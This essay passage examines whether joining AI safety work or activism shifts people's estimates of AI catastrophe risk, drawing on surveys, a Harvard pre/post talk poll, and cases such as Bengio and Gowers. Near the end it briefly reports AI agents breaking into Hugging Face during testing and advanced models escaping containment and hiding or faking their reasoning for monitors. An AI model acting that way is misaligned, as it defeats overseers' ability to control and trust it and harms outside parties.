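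Newcomers and narrowly rejected applicants could both forecast developments of this kind, such as whether companies will adopt a particular safety test. Suppose the newcomers give 40 welcome developments an average probability of 70%, the rejected applicants give them 52%, and 20 happen. The newcomers would then have been too hopeful by 20 percentage points and the rejected applicants by two. If the newcomers had instead been more accurate than the rejected applicants, this would suggest that they had learned something.

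The comparison group matters here because a whole group of forecasters can make the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. A newcomer who had also thought it unlikely would have shown no special bias.

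In the same tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. A good short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer one person's catastrophe estimate to another's. Comparing people's answers to similar short-term questions before and after they joined can still show whether their forecasts became too hopeful.

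## What is known about people in AI safety work and activism

People who work on AI risk tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than other AI researchers do. In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey for a summit of leaders in work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gives a median of 5% for a similar outcome.

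The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The summit question did not mention AI, so it also covered disasters such as nuclear war. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power over their future. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said at least 70%.

The summit's organisers chose whom to invite, and the results include only people who agreed to share their answers. One critic complained that the guest list favoured particular views, and that the organisers had recommended memos by some of the field's central figures before the poll. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. Another commenter listed groups with different outlooks, including PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers and the Machine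 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. If the summit underrepresented all three, the bias could go either way, since academics tend to be less worried than the other two groups.

Field asked safety researchers and other AI experts to rate their agreement with the same nine statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The table shows the average ratings for four of the statements. "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

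| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The differences are large, but safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most. Their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field carried out the survey.

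Field's two viewpoints are clusters of beliefs. People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that people can always switch them off. Those with the opposite view expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Believing that people can always switch AIs off means believing that the hazard is controllable, which is different from believing that one can influence it oneself.

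People who knew more about AI safety were also less confident that AIs can be turned off. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Reading about AI safety may have changed people's minds, or worried people may have been more likely to read about it.

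### Older surveys

In May 2021, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk answered a short survey about how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median estimate was 30% and the mean about 40%. The five respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%. Both groups worked on AI risk, so involvement alone can't explain the fourfold difference. Colleagues may have influenced one another, or people may have chosen employers who already agreed with them.

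Another survey from the same period asked 75 people how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, both overall and if their own intellectual community did no further work on AI safety and governance. That community included effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 23% | 10% |
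| Risk without the community's further work | 32% | 25% |

On the means, respondents expected the community to remove a little over a quarter of the risk. This is a substantial belief in collective efficacy, and yet their overall estimates were still high by most people's standards. (The survey offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have encouraged low answers.)

In the 2023 survey, researchers also reported how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or very little thought had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this result to argue that people who were already worried did not inflate the survey's main finding. The result is also slight evidence against the idea that thinking about AI risk strongly changes estimates in either direction, though thinking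 about a danger is different from taking a job to prevent it.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. These answers cannot be compared with the medians above, because someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about losing her job.

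### Why insiders' higher estimates do not show an effect of joining

As with the antinuclear activists, a selection effect can make insiders' estimates higher than everyone else's even if joining lowers them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 engineers estimate the risk from AI at 40%, and the other 900 estimate it at 5%. Twenty of the more worried group take up safety work, along with nine of the others. If joining then lowers each person's estimate by a quarter, the 29 who joined average 22%, while the 971 who didn't average 8%. The average among those who joined is almost three times as high, even though joining lowered each of their estimates.

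At least one prominent person in AI safety was worried about the risk before he joined the field. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, and he also saw little future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. He later founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

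Even going to a lecture selects for worried people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Before the talk began, the median respondent put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment in the range from 40% to 60%. The question was adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%. The new wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the difference, but the talk itself cannot.

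For the same reason, estimates that individual insiders publish do not show how their work has affected those estimates. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills humanity at roughly 50% in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the risk at one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). A leading Anthropic researcher puts it at more than 10% in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

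### Asking the same people twice

At the Harvard event, 89 people answered the same questions before and after. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and it rose most among people who knew least about the subject.

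| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups gave similar estimates before the event, so extreme answers drifting back towards the average probably don't fully explain the later differences between them. A more likely explanation is that newcomers had more to learn from an hour of argument. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, and if people who changed their minds were equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time.

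Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. This ruled out one way for a feeling of agency to affect the answers, since someone newly hopeful about a treaty was supposed to set that hope aside. The audience also hadn't joined anything. They had heard one of the best-known advocates for alarm make his case, and some may have felt that he expected a higher estimate from them, although the poll was anonymous.

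Field tried something similar with experts. Participants rated the nine statements, read a short, randomly assigned text and rated the statements again. The text was either one of three warnings about technology or a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants' concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The result is also consistent with the Harvard data, in which people who already knew the arguments changed their views least.

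Neither study followed people as they started a job or joined a campaign, but both show that the measured change depends on when the first interview takes place. Suppose a newcomer's estimate of the risk rises from 30% to 42% during an introductory course, then falls to 36% during a year of safety work. A researcher who first interviewed her before the course would report a rise of six points, while one who first interviewed her on her first day at work would report a fall of six points.

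### Joining first and worrying later

Gowers, also a mathematician, took the steps in the opposite order from Tsimerman, getting involved before he decided to study the subject properly. He was more anxious about climate change than about AI when Tsimerman invited him onto the new institute's scientific advisory panel. He accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be about AI and wanted more people to think about it. He writes that until recently he had relied on the sort of arguments that make people who know the subject roll their eyes.

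Gowers had been avoiding the question of how likely AI was to kill everyone. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of it happening within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, having heard that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

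In Witte's model, people deny a danger because they feel unable to do anything about it, but Gowers avoided thinking about AI risk because he might have to do something. Joining AI safety work or activism could weaken that motive, because people who already contribute have less to fear from finding out that they should. If so, involvement might raise risk estimates even among people who never felt helpless.

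His case can't establish this, because he also saw new evidence. Between agreeing to join and publishing his essay, he learned more about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into another company, Hugging Face. He also read Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Either could have made him take the risk more seriously even if he had turned the invitation down.

### Yoshua Bengio's two changes of mind

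Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, has publicly changed his mind about AI risk in both directions. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control to superhuman AIs. He had known the arguments for more than a decade. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said he had read some of the safety literature and supervised a student who was very worried, but had assumed the danger was far off. He was working on making AI smarter at the time, and "you want to feel good about your work".

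After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he couldn't go on as before because he was thinking about his children's future. He looked for someone to reassure him and talked to people who thought everything would be fine, but they did not convince him.

Bengio says that his involvement in building AI kept his concern low. But a researcher who builds something has an obvious reason to believe that it is safe, whereas the work of someone trying to prevent a disaster looks more worthwhile if the danger is serious. Bengio was also recalling his motives after he had changed his mind, and he may now blame them for what was partly a reasonable belief that advanced AI was decades away.

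Bengio's second change was towards optimism. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. In 2025 he had launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI. LawZero aims to train a system to judge which statements are probably true, instead of to please people or pursue goals. Bengio said that this work had made him very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem.

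Bengio's case is similar to that of the engineer who feels better after a year of safety work, and it is just as hard to interpret. He told Wiblin that his optimism came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would have a vanishingly small chance of doing something bad of its own accord. A sound proof is evidence and should reassure anyone who checks it. But he had not yet published the mathematics, and the project was his own, so he may also have had a founder's faith in it. He acknowledged to Goldman that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risk shared his view. Critics doubt that the approach would be so technically solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

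Researchers with no stake in LawZero could help settle the question by checking the proofs. If they become about as hopeful as Bengio, the mathematics is probably the reason for his optimism. If they find the proofs correct but remain much less hopeful, they may doubt that the conditions are realistic or that companies will adopt the design. It would then be more plausible that Bengio's attachment to the project contributes to his optimism.

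He has not expressed the change as a probability, and it may apply to only part of the risk. By April 2026 he thought a small group using AI to seize power was probably a more likely disaster than an accidental loss of control, partly because he could now see how to avoid losing control. Suppose he had put loss of control at 30% and a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship at 20%, then lowered the first figure to 15% and left the second unchanged. Dictatorship would become the more likely disaster even though his estimate of it had not risen, and his total estimate of the risk would fall by much less than half.

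### Less anxiety without a lower estimate

In 2026, Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed about 80 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Rodriguez reports that some of them said they became less anxious once they began concrete work. They were describing their feelings, so their answers don't show whether they also came to think a catastrophe was less likely.

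Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for and against whatever they fear. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have already studied the evidence on existential risk and concluded that the problem really is bad. He recommends acceptance instead, and compares it to the attitude of a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. When he asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled her fear, she said she would turn it way down, but not to zero.

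A longtime PauseAI volunteer tells every new volunteer that action is "the antidote to anxiety". But for about a year from March 2023, the volunteer grew steadily more anxious while donating money, helping with AI safety projects and campaigning online. The turning point came when the volunteer, after a breakdown one evening, decided to start a local group in Arizona. Handing out flyers was frightening at first, but almost everyone was nice. The volunteer no longer feels anxious about the end of the world, only about talking to people and preparing presentations.

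This person also has a strong sense of personal influence. After a single meeting, a state legislator drafted a bill on AI transparency, and the volunteer believes that effort can do a surprising amount to create political will. But the volunteer also thinks it more likely than not that we will all die soon. Action seems to have brought calm and confidence without bringing that estimate below 50%. Someone can evidently feel effective and unafraid while holding a high estimate of risk, although this volunteer's estimate may have fallen from an even higher one.

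The volunteer's year of growing anxiety also shows that "taking part" covers very different activities. Donating and campaigning online brought the volunteer no relief, perhaps because of guilt about holding back. A study that treated everyone who had ever helped a campaign as equally involved would miss this difference. It could also miss volunteers who left because action didn't calm them.

### A wish to matter

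Some critics suspect that involvement inflates estimates of risk. A writer with a background in mathematics and computer science, who once considered working on AI safety, has described a personal motive for believing in the risk. The writer says these skills already offered money, respect and enjoyable work, so the only thing left to want was cosmic significance. The writer wanted the risk to be real because preventing human extinction would provide that significance.

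The writer also blamed two other habits. The first was describing software as if it were a person. A "self-driving car" sounds like something with intentions, while a "pre-driven car" sounds like a machine that follows rules its manufacturer wrote. The second was expressing tiny probabilities as percentages, since it feels absurd to write thirty zeros after a decimal point. After noticing all three habits, the writer became much more sceptical of AI risk and gave up the idea of working on it.

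This account is candid, but it is one person's introspection, and a motive for a belief does not make the belief false. The writer also preferred to call AI systems "classification algorithms", a poor description of more recent systems such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Still, the story illustrates another selection effect. A person who decides that the danger is imaginary will probably not enter the field, so surveys of people who work in it will not include her low estimate.

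A wish to matter and a feeling of agency should affect different parts of a risk estimate. The wish to matter gives people a reason to exaggerate how bad things would be if nobody acted, because this makes their work more important. A feeling of agency should lead them to exaggerate how much the work achieves. Someone with both could end up with a higher or lower overall estimate. The effect of wanting to matter should also have a limit, because nobody's work can make a difference if doom is certain. It therefore better explains an estimate of 40% than one of 99%.

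The summit survey provides a weak test of whether attendees exaggerated the danger they were best known for studying. If they had, one might expect them to want more money spent on it. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). Only 15% chose technical AI safety research as one of up to three areas most in need of significantly more resources. But many of them may work on policy or advocacy, which ranked highest, and some may have answered as if dividing a fixed budget.

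Wiblin objects to this kind of explanation in general. Critics say that people like him want to believe their safety work is important, which he finds frustrating and not credible. He expects AI developers to be just as unpersuaded when others tell them they only want to feel good about their jobs. Bengio agrees that people must still answer each argument on its merits. His own reasons for acting don't require a high estimate of the risk, since he says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying would be unacceptable to him.

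### Growing alarm inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies have professional and financial reasons to believe their products are safe, so their alarm is harder to explain as wishful thinking than a campaigner's. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

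These employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not. According to the sources, the companies have found the models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The timing also suggests that events changed people's minds. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 2026), a source said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the laboratories think about safety.

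The reports suggest that people who work on these systems every day did not stay fairly calm, which they should have done if a feeling of agency usually outweighed evidence. But the sources gave no probabilities, and alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Many employees also work on making models more capable, so they aren't a good sample of people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

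A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If personal control made the danger seem smaller, senior staff should be the least concerned, because they presumably have more influence over what their company does. But they probably also know more about the unreleased models, which could raise their concern more than control lowers it. The remark is also only one former employee's impression.

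The employees' alarm might even fit the explanation that a sense of control lowers estimates of risk. Multiple employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that their companies would choose profits over safety. Staff who feel that nobody listens to them have lost some of their sense of control, which could have raised their estimates of the risk beyond any effect of the test results. A study could check this by comparing employees who have seen the same test results but differ in how much say they have over whether a model is released.
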